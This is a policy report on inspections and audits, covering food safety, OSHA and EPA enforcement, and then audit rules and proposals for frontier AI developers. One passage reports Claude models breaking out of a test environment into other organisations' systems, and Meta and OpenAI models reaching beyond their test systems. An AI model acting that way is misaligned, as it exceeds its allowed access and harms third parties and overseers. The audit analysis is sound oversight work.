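Food companies also hire private auditors, often because their customers want proof that a plant is safe. In 2008, an auditor paid by the Peanut Corporation of America rated its factory in Georgia "superior". Within months, the company's products caused a salmonella outbreak in which nine people died. In 2011, a private auditor gave the same rating to Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado. Later that year, more than 30 people died from listeria infections after eating the farm's melons.

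These cases show that a plant can pass a private audit shortly before it causes many deaths. They cannot be used to estimate how often such audits fail, because we know about them from the outbreaks and have no matching record of hazards that private auditors caught in time. They also do not prove that the fee was to blame. An auditor with no conflict of interest can still miss contamination, which is usually invisible, or follow a checklist that leaves out the main hazard.

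### Inspectors who are new to a site

Government inspectors do not depend on restaurants for business, but they also differ in what they report at the same site. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, examined 426,831 restaurant inspections in Florida from 2003 to 2010. Inspectors visiting a restaurant for the first time reported an average of 9.4 violations, 27 percent more than the 7.4 reported by inspectors who had been there before. For critical violations, the gap was 37 percent. Reported violations jumped when a new inspector arrived, fell sharply at that inspector's second visit, and then changed little until the next new inspector came.

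Jin and Lee considered whether the gap arose because the state sent new inspectors to dirtier restaurants. It remained when they used only changes of inspector linked to retirements and new hiring in the area. They also thought bribery unlikely, because only 1.6 percent of regular inspections led to a fine and a separate branch set the amount.

They offer two other explanations. Restaurants may learn what a particular inspector cares about. If the usual inspector is strict about bathrooms but lenient about fridges, staff will clean the bathrooms and neglect the fridges until someone else comes. Inspectors may also look less carefully at a place they know, especially at areas where they found nothing wrong last time.

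To separate these explanations, Jin and Lee estimated each inspector's strictness from all the restaurants that person visited. After adjusting for strictness, they found that a new inspector still reported 13 to 18 percent more violations than the previous one would have on a second visit. They attribute this to greater attention, which would explain roughly half to two-thirds of the original gap. However, they could not observe attention, and a new inspector might also report more minor faults to be on the safe side.

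Private auditors show a similar pattern. Jin and Lee cite a 2016 study by Short, Toffel and Hugill of nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories supplying global brands. Auditors reported more violations at factories they had not audited before. Teams reported fewer violations when they had less training or experience, when all their members were men, and when the supplier paid instead of the buyer. But nobody assigned the teams at random, so some of these differences may reflect which factories each kind of team visited. For example, suppliers that pay for their own audits may run better factories.

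### Tired inspectors and the previous visit

When a visit takes place also affects what inspectors report. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) found that food inspectors cite fewer violations the longer they have been inspecting that day, and when a visit may keep them at work late. An earlier version of the study covered 12,017 inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey, according to Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors' schedules could end many violations*. The Counter, a news outlet, reported that citations fell by 3.2 percent with each additional inspection in a day and were 5.1 percent lower when a visit might prolong the inspector's shift. Jin and Lee also found that Florida's inspectors reported fewer violations as the day went on.

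Inspectors cited more violations after visiting a place in poor condition, especially one that had got worse since its last inspection. A restaurant's score can therefore depend partly on how clean another restaurant was. In the earlier version, inspectors found only 2.4 violations per visit on average, so one more or one fewer makes a large difference.

Ibanez and Toffel estimate that inspectors would detect 11 percent more violations if the effects of the daily schedule disappeared and the effect of the previous visit doubled. Managers could achieve part of this increase by limiting inspections per day and sending inspectors to the riskiest places first. Doubling the effect of the previous visit would be harder, because inspectors would have to react to every site as strongly as they do after seeing a bad one.

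The claimed health benefits are much less convincing. Food Safety News reports that the researchers expected about 241,000 additional citations a year across the United States to prevent 19 million illnesses. Each citation would have to prevent almost 80 illnesses, and together they would prevent about 40 percent of all foodborne illness in the country. It is implausible that detecting 11 percent more violations would have such a large effect, given how poorly inspection scores predict outbreaks.

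### Is it worth rotating inspectors?

If new inspectors find more violations, a regulator could change inspectors more often. Jin and Lee simulated assigning inspectors at random within each Florida district. Under this policy, new inspectors would make more than 80 percent of visits instead of 27 percent, and the average number of reported violations would rise by 11 percent for non-critical violations and 18 percent for critical ones.

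Rotating inspectors through random assignment would require more travel, however, because Florida's inspectors mostly work near their homes. Based on the simulation, they would find more critical violations in total only if the extra travel reduced inspections by less than about 15 percent. For non-critical violations, the limit is about 10 percent.

Training could in theory achieve far more than random assignment. Jin and Lee calculate that if every inspector were as strict as the strictest, the increase in reported critical violations would be 12 times as large. But inspectors would then report roughly three times as many critical violations as they do now, and some would probably be trivial or mistaken. Florida already gave new inspectors at least 120 hours of training in their first year, and they still differed greatly. More training might make them more consistent, but there is no evidence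 that it could make them all as strict as the strictest.

A new inspector also has to learn how the site works, which matters little in a restaurant kitchen but much more in a complicated business. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time when they have a lot to learn, as a financial auditor does with a client's books. When the US Congress reformed company audits in 2002, three former chairmen of the financial regulator argued for compulsory rotation, but it was not adopted.

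Gujarat's old system shows that rotating auditors is not enough by itself. Plants had to change auditors after three years, but they could choose another lenient one. A regulator that wants both auditors who know the site and a fresh view could keep an auditor at a site for several years and send someone else to recheck a random sample of the work.

### Why let firms pay for their own auditors?

The strongest practical reason to use private auditors is capacity. Florida's rules called for three inspections of each restaurant a year, but staff shortages kept the average below two in most years. Private auditors can expand with demand, without waiting for a larger public budget. They may also have skills that a regulator lacks or cannot afford to employ. Gujarat's audit teams had to include people with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology.

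Private firms may also work faster. After competitors entered Chile's vehicle-testing markets, inspections took 26 percent less time, but Barahona and colleagues could not tell whether this was because of better service or less careful testing. They found no improvement in other aspects of service, such as cleanliness and signs.

Reputation can give auditors a reason to be honest even when clients pay them. A client that needs to convince others has little reason to hire an audit firm nobody trusts. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence from Gujarat that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even under the old rules. They suggest that reputation works better where a few large firms dominate the market, but add that recent American history shows that even there it is not enough without oversight. Bennett and colleagues cite research by Becker and Milbourn on credit-rating agencies,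 which are paid by the companies whose bonds they rate. Ratings rose after a third agency entered the market, although one might have expected more competition to make accuracy more valuable.

An inspector's concern for its reputation is a weak safeguard when the client mainly needs a pass and the people at risk cannot judge the inspection. Drivers benefit from a false emissions result while others breathe the pollution, and a false reading at a Gujarat factory could go undetected for years because nobody repeated the measurement. The incentives are better when the client wants to find its own faults. In the American jail trial, deaths fell even though the auditors scored jails more generously than the researchers did. A lenient auditor can still help a client that wants to improve, but a regulator that relies on the auditor's verdict needs an independent way to check it.

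## What has to follow an inspection?

An inspector's findings reduce harm only if someone acts on them. The clearest causal evidence is for publicity. When OSHA issued a press release about one workplace's violations, inspectors later found far fewer violations at similar workplaces nearby. In an experiment in Bangladesh, garment factories complied better with a safety law when foreign buyers enforced it. Fines probably help too, but the evidence is weaker because inspectors fine the workplaces with the most to fix. Estimates of the benefit of raising fines for repeat offenders come only from a model. Extra visits are not enough by themselves, since doubling inspections in Gujarat barely improved compliance.

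### Is it the fine or the visit?

*A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections* (Haviland, Burns and colleagues, 2012) compared inspections that ended in a penalty with those that did not. It used compensation claims to count injuries at single-site manufacturers in Pennsylvania from 1998 to 2005. Inspections with penalties reduced lost-time injuries by an average of 19 to 24 percent a year over the next two years, while those without penalties had no such effect.

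Penalties also had no such effect at workplaces with fewer than 20 or more than 250 employees. Very small firms have so few injuries that a real effect would be hard to detect, and a fine of a few thousand dollars may matter little to a large firm.

Inspections with penalties became much less effective between 1979 and 1998. Gray and Mendeloff (2005), in *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries*, estimated that an inspection with a penalty reduced lost-workday injuries by about 19 percent in 1979–85, 11 percent in 1987–91 and 1 percent in 1992–98. They could not fully explain the decline. Across the whole period, inspections with penalties were still more effective than those without.

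The fined workplaces may have been worse to begin with. Suppose there are 200 factories, half of which have a broken machine guard. Inspectors visit them all, every manager with a broken guard repairs it, and injuries fall at those 100 factories. A few weeks later OSHA fines the same 100. The fines contributed nothing, but comparing fined and unfined factories would make it look as though only fines work. Injuries at fined workplaces might also fall through regression to the mean, because a serious accident can both bring an inspector and make a fine likely.

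The studies answer this objection only in part. If the method always produced a large effect, it would have done so in 1992–98 as well. But the estimate recovered around the time OSHA changed how it chose workplaces. Li and Singleton explain that before 1999 OSHA targeted dangerous industries rather than individual workplaces. Targeting individual workplaces could have made inspections more useful, but it could also have increased regression to the mean.

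In *What kinds of injuries do OSHA inspections prevent?* (2010), Haviland and colleagues found that inspections with penalties reduced injuries unrelated to any safety standard as well as related ones. They conclude that some managers go beyond what the rules require. But a factory recovering from an unlucky year would also have fewer injuries of every kind, so a decline across all types doesn't by itself show that the penalties caused it. Citations for missing protective equipment had the largest effect, which is harder to attribute to luck.

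Li and Singleton's cutoff study avoids the objection, but it cannot separate the effect of fines from the effect of visits. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a penalty by 15.4 percentage points, about two-thirds as much as it raised the chance of an inspection. The data are consistent with inspections preventing an average of 1.8 cases per 100 workers whether or not a fine followed, and also with only the inspections that led to a fine preventing injuries, in which case each prevented about 2.6 cases per 100 workers.

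Pooling more studies does not help much in determining whether inspections need fines to reduce injuries. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) combined European and North American research and found that inspected workplaces had a 25 percent lower risk of injury than uninspected ones (confidence interval 3 to 43 percent). That estimate covers inspections both with and without fines.

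Better evidence comes from the effect of fines on other firms, which can't be explained simply by the fined plant being unusually bad. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that EPA inspections ending in a fine substantially reduced violations across the state, while those without a fine had no detectable effect (reported in Johnson 2017, *Regulation by Shaming*). States might also have changed other things when they began to fine more, but the finding is still a good reason to think that fines deter violations.

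### More visits, but to cleaner plants

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether more frequent inspections reduce pollution. In an experiment that overlapped with the trial of private auditors in Gujarat, they doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator also had to assign the extra visits at random. The plants with the higher inspection rate complied only slightly more than the others.

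Duflo and colleagues think the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, but could visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. The extra visits were assigned at random and found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose. The regulator rarely imposed severe penalties on plants that weren't extreme violators, so most plants had little to fear from an extra visit.

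Suppose 5 plants in 100 are extreme violators. Twenty random visits will find one of them on average. If officials know enough to triple their chances, twenty visits to plants they choose will find three, and the regulator can threaten three times as many of the worst polluters with closure. Random selection wasted fewer visits in OSHA's lottery because every workplace in it had already reported a high injury rate.

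Duflo and colleagues estimate, using a model fitted to the experiment, that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The experiment did not test this directly, because no group received extra visits chosen by officials. The model also suggests that officials had poor information about pollution, so better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

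### Why fines rise for repeat offenders

An agency can also make its fines depend on what a firm did after the last inspection. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer use a simple two-year case in an appendix to *Escalation of Scrutiny* to show why this can achieve the same repairs with fewer fines. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

In this example, a plant has one violation in the first year. A repair costs $8,000 and has an 80 percent chance of removing the violation. The plant also has a 25 percent chance of a new violation in the second year, whether or not it attempts the repair. Inspectors come every year and find every violation. For each of three rules, the table shows the smallest fine that makes the repair worthwhile and how much the plant should still expect to pay in fines if it attempts the repair.

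| Rule | Fine needed | Expected fines despite a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Same fine for each open violation, every year | $10,000 | $14,500 |
| Fine only when two violations are open | $40,000 | $2,000 |
| Fine only in the second year, if the plant did not attempt a repair | $8,000 | $0 |

Under the first rule, a repair reduces the expected number of open violations in the second year by 0.8, so the fine must satisfy

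**0.8 × fine = $8,000**

which gives $10,000. The plant also pays $10,000 in the first year, before it has had a chance to repair anything, and that payment gives it no reason to act. It should expect another $4,500 in the second year, because the repair may fail or a new violation may appear.

The second rule removes the useless first-year fine. A repair lowers the chance of having two open violations from 25 to 5 percent, so a fine of $40,000 is enough. The third rule punishes only plants whose records show that they ignored the problem. If the threat is credible, every plant attempts the repair and none pays a fine.

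Fewer fines are an advantage only if fining burdens the regulator, as the model assumes. Otherwise, the regulator could charge every plant for the damage its pollution does.

The EPA does something similar under the Clean Air Act by designating some plants as high priority violators, which then face more inspections and larger fines. In an earlier version of the study, Blundell and colleagues (2018) describe a Texas oil refinery that leaked benzene and other pollutants in 2011 after someone closed a valve that should have stayed open. The refinery became a high priority violator. After a smaller release in 2012, it was fined double the usual amount. The extra scrutiny ended in 2013, after the owner had made two investments in pollution control.

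Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) used seven years of records from American industrial plants to infer how costly managers find fines, inspections and repairs. They then simulated a system in which repeat offenders face the same fines as other violators. They estimate that ending escalation in this way would raise pollution damage by 164 percent if total fines stayed the same, and that the EPA would have to increase fines by 519 percent to keep pollution at its current level. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that making fines rise even faster for high priority violators would achieve little more.

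The logic of escalating fines is sound, but the size of these effects is uncertain because the estimates depend on a model. The study did not observe what happens when the EPA stops escalating fines. The researchers also had to infer most repairs from events such as the EPA closing a case. In Texas, only 45 percent of the inferred investments matched a state record of pollution-control equipment being installed within a year. Some of the rest may have been other kinds of repair, and the state's records can lag.

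### What one press release can do

In 2009, OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The releases named the employer, described the violations and went to local newspapers and trade publications. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared workplaces near an employer fined just above the cutoff with those near an employer fined just below it.

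OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so employers had no reason to aim for a penalty just below it, and the number of penalties does not jump at that point. The offices didn't follow the rule exactly. In the main comparison, crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by 24 percentage points.

Inspectors later found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres of an employer just over the cutoff than at those near an employer just under it. Johnson divides this difference by the increase in the chance of a press release at the cutoff, and estimates that one release prevented 1.68 violations per inspection, 73 percent of the average of 2.3. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.9, so the true effect could be much smaller. The upper end of the interval is impossible, because violations can't fall by more than their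 average.

The evidence that an effect exists is stronger than the evidence for its size. Two OSHA regions had used the $40,000 cutoff for years before 2009, and Johnson found a similar improvement around it there. Johnson found no effect around $40,000 in the other regions, where that amount had no special meaning at the time, or around false cutoffs at other amounts.

OSHA records violations only at the workplaces it inspects, which could bias the result. If a press release leads the most dangerous employers to improve, they will have fewer accidents and therefore fewer inspections prompted by accidents, which changes the mix of workplaces inspected. Johnson therefore repeated the analysis using only programmed inspections, which do not depend on an accident or complaint. The results in the 2017 draft were almost the same.

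Around the cutoff, violations that inspectors considered most likely to cause serious harm also fell, from an average of 0.70 to about 0.53 per inspection. Inspections triggered by a death or by several workers going to hospital fell by 0.13 per group of neighbouring workplaces over three years. That is 47 percent of the average, although the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

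Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. The 2017 draft put the number at 40 or more, counting only workplaces within 5 kilometres. The larger figure seems to come from counting workplaces over a wider area. According to Johnson's 2022 slides, employers up to 50 kilometres away improved 75 percent as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them.

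The comparison concerns violations, so it does not mean that a press release prevents as many injuries as 210 inspections. Publicity increases the effect of inspections but cannot replace them, because OSHA has nothing to publicise until an inspector has found serious violations and the agency has imposed a large fine.

The lack of publicity may also explain why inspections in OSHA's lottery had no significant effect on other companies nearby, whose managers may never have heard about them. Press releases had a larger effect in places where the main newspaper was smaller and more likely to cover them.

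### Why did the neighbours respond?

Johnson thinks managers cleaned up more because they worried about their own workers than because the news taught them that OSHA imposes large fines. If a similar story appeared about their employer, workers might demand higher pay, press for repairs or leave. In counties where unions were relatively common, a press release reduced violations by 1.77 per inspection at workplaces within 10 kilometres. Where unions were less common, Johnson found no effect. The pattern was similar when Johnson compared states that have laws making it harder for unions to collect fees with states that don't.

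Unions were not randomly distributed, and places where they are strong differ in other ways, such as their industries and politics. But the violations described in the press release fell by the same amount as other violations. If managers were only learning about OSHA's priorities, the described violations should have fallen more. This suggests that managers were concerned more broadly with safety or reputation, though they may have expected stricter enforcement of every rule.

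Restaurant grades work by influencing customers, but few people buying chicken know which plant processed it or how safe that plant's workers are. For workplace hazards like these, workers may be the most important audience for inspection results.

### Buyers and safety committees in Bangladesh

Foreign buyers can threaten a factory with the loss of its orders, which may cost far more than a government fine. Many clothing brands agreed to use this threat in Bangladesh after the Rana Plaza building collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. Under the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, a binding agreement between brands and trade unions, independent engineers inspected factories and published their findings. Brands had to stop buying from suppliers that refused to make the required repairs.

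The Accord required factories to repair each hazard its engineers found, backed by a credible penalty, and factories fixed many of them. The number of deaths this prevented is much harder to estimate, because the brands did not choose factories at random, and the government and a second group of buyers began their own inspections at about the same time. Building collapses are also so rare that a few years without one are weak evidence that the Accord worked.

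Laura Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024) provides experimental evidence on worker voice. Bangladeshi law required factories to have safety committees of managers and workers, but many factories did not fully comply. Boudreau worked with a group of multinational buyers and 84 of their suppliers, and the buyers enforced the requirement at a randomly chosen group of factories. Compliance rose at those factories and safety indicators improved slightly, with no detectable loss of productivity. The gains were concentrated in factories that were already better managed.

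The experiment shows that pressure from buyers can make a neglected law work better. It was too small to measure the effect on serious accidents, and it could not separate the effect of workers' influence on the committees from that of buyers' pressure on managers. A committee may also need managers who can act on its reports, which would explain why the badly run factories gained so little.

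## Which audits of frontier AI developers are required or proposed?

No American law yet requires frontier developers to let an outsider audit their safety work. Illinois will be the first state to require this, starting in 2028. Six companies have voluntarily promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, but the promise includes no date for finishing an audit. California and New York require developers to publish their safety rules, but not to have an auditor check that they follow those rules. A European Union code of practice asks signatories to bring in outside evaluators, with exceptions. Researchers have proposed much deeper audits, including some that nobody yet knows how to carry out.

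### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

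1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

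The concern about break-ins was topical because Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the systems set up for them.

The accord had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

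Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. The auditor may also start a month before the company has minimum standards to audit against, and the board committee may meet before the auditor has reported anything.

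The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms the same way. Companies face no penalty for breaking the accord, according to *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (PYMNTS, 2026). They may still want to avoid the embarrassment of missing a public deadline, but outsiders can see whether a company has hired an auditor much more easily than whether the audit is good.

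Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, which sells AI audits, objects in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might assess controls that it had helped to design, or agree to leave out the main risks, and the developer could still claim to have kept its promise. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, also wants rules for auditors, and argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both firms would gain from rules that kept out cheaper rivals, so their remedies deserve close examination. But the accord does leave the gap that Desai describes, and Illinois has filled only part of it.

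### What Illinois will require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first American law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The act counts a developer as large if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

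The Act concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

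From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework and hire a third party each year to audit its compliance. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the audit duty begins. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority.

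The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in technical experts. The Act does not limit how many years an auditor can serve the same developer, nor does it stop a developer from replacing an auditor whose report it disliked.

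Auditors may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published under the Act. The developer can make them read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. These limits protect trade secrets and security, but an auditor without notes may struggle to defend a disputed finding. The Act does not expressly give auditors the right to test models or interview staff, so they may have to argue that such access is necessary.

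Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must generally describe what kind of material it removed and why. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

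The Act has no deadline for the auditor to deliver the report. A developer that hired an auditor in January 2028 could receive the findings many months later without clearly breaking the law, although a delay of more than a year would be hard to reconcile with an annual audit.

A developer that skips the audit can be fined as much as $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that. The same maximums apply if it violates its own framework, makes materially false statements about its compliance or fails to report a serious incident. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue. The Act contains no specific penalty for an auditor who files a false report.

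### California, New York and the EU

Illinois built on two earlier laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three laws make large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the laws share a template and Illinois added the audit to it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this addition a move from disclosure to independent verification.

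California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. A large developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risk, but need not use any. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Reporting deadlines help officials respond to an accident, but they do not let outsiders regularly inspect what happens before one.

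The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models, and its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) offers one way to show compliance. Companies can decline to sign the code, but they must still obey the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models for severe risks, as well as running their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

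An evaluation of this kind tests what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, while an Illinois audit checks whether the company followed its rules. A company could pass either check and fail the other. For example, its model might do well in tests even though managers had ignored the company's procedure for approving releases.

The EU's penalties are also much larger. Under the AI Act as passed in 2024, providers of general-purpose models face fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, which is 300 times the maximum for a first violation in Illinois.

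| Rule | Outside check | Who chooses the checker | What the checker may see | What the company publishes | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | The company | No rule reported | No rule reported | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit from 2028 | The company | Necessary materials, under the company's security rules | Summary and redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
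| New York RAISE Act | None required | – | – | Safety framework | $1 million for a first violation |
| California SB 53 | None required | – | – | Safety framework and reports on new models | $1 million per violation |
| EU code of practice | Evaluation of the model, with exceptions | The company | Enough access to test the model | Summaries, where needed to manage risk | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |

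A federal law could change the American rules. In June, Rep. Obernolte's office released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, with a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. Illinois will let developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own Act if the federal requirements for audits and incident reports are at least roughly as strict. The accord would probably not qualify, because it creates no requirements that a company could violate.

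### Checking a company against its own rules

The Illinois audit resembles a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an independent reviewer assess whether a company follows its own safety framework.

For example, a framework might forbid the release of any model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, unless filters block such requests. The reviewer would check whether staff ran the relevant test before release, whether the result reached someone with the power to delay the release, and whether the filters were working on release day. The reviewer would not have to decide whether the test was hard enough or the risk was acceptable.

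Homewood and colleagues leave each company to decide who does the review, what evidence the reviewers see, how they judge compliance, what the company publishes, how the findings affect its decisions and when the reviews take place. For each choice, the paper sets out a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option. Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but also to cost money, create security risks and perhaps damage the company's reputation.

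A compliance review is practical because the company has already written the standard, but a company that promises little can pass easily. Illinois may add to this problem, since a developer risks a fine for breaking a strict framework but not for keeping to a vague one. The Act limits vagueness somewhat by requiring a framework to cover ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased models and the dangers of using a model inside the company. The developer must also publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. But the Act doesn't specify how low a risk threshold should be or how strong the safeguards must be.

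### What would a more thorough audit involve?

The fullest proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), asks auditors to judge the rules as well as compliance with them. It defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous third-party check in which auditors verify a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on deep but secure access to non-public information.

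The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, because testing a released model cannot reveal dangerous use of an unreleased one, weak computer security, or managers who overrule their safety staff.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

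| Level | What the audit can support | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Yes, at the peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | A broader assessment of risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Greater confidence, with fewer assumptions about whether the company's information is reliable | No |
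| AAL-4 | Confidence that the company is not deceiving the auditor about anything material | No |

The difference matters if a company withholds evidence. Suppose its staff run a dangerous-capability test five times and give the auditor only the three reassuring results. An auditor who relies on files the company supplies could report those results accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion. An auditor with access to computing records might notice that the company ran more tests than it reported. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to rule out even a determined effort to hide the other tests.

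Illinois's audit does not match any level exactly. It covers company-wide controls, as AAL-2 would, but the Act does not require the auditor to test a model or find independent evidence for the developer's statements. Two auditors could therefore both comply with the Act and provide very different amounts of assurance.

For deeper audits, Brundage and colleagues would let auditors interview staff and see model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, and minutes or other records of its decisions. Their access would depend on the audit's scope and level of assurance. A few auditors might read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system might summarise information that the company could not safely share.

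Brundage and colleagues propose protecting auditors' independence by requiring them to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between an audit firm and the companies it audits. They also propose standard contract terms to make it harder for developers to shop around for a favourable auditor. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they check, but do not require such a system to be in place before audits start.

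A company can change its model or safeguards within days, so an annual report would not be enough. The paper recommends that auditors periodically examine things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, carry out extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and use software to monitor changes continuously. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding remained valid, and the finding would expire when those conditions no longer held.

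Many of the people behind the proposal have a professional interest in AI audits. Brundage works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes them, and other contributors come from METR, Apollo Research, the AI Underwriting Company and UL Solutions, which evaluate, insure or certify technology. Their experience is useful for judging what auditors can do, but their estimate of how much auditing society needs is not disinterested. According to the paper, not all contributors endorse every claim.

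### Public or private auditors?

Brundage and colleagues want private companies and non-profits to do most of the auditing, because they doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise, staff or flexibility. But they want a public check on the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American non-profit body that oversees auditors of listed companies. This "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over the oversight body's standards.

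*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which draws on audit systems in nine industries, recommends a larger role for the state. Public bodies would be directly involved in the tests most critical to safety, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Under public oversight, private auditors could examine management and security and test models from the outside.

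They divide the work this way because the risks are large, the information is sensitive and a developer's claims are expensive to verify. A secret about how to bypass a model's safeguards could endanger the public if it leaked, so there is a case for limiting how many people know it and putting them under government security rules. Private auditors already examine management and computer security in many industries, so they can apply more of their existing methods to those areas at AI companies.

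Stein and colleagues suggest that if a government took on the technical tests in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU, it might need hundreds of staff, as regulators of nuclear power and medicines do. Case studies can show how such arrangements work, but not whether copying one would make AI safer. Both proposals include private auditors and public oversight, so they are easier to combine than their different emphases suggest. They differ mainly over who should do the most sensitive technical work.

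### Objections to compulsory audits

Illinois's audit requirement was controversial among some industry groups, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. One objection is that auditors have no settled standard for deciding whether a frontier model is safe. Illinois requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but those standards do not specify how much help with a biological weapon is too much. Brundage and colleagues accept that even the rules for working with outside assessors are at an early stage, and worry that audits could become box-ticking.

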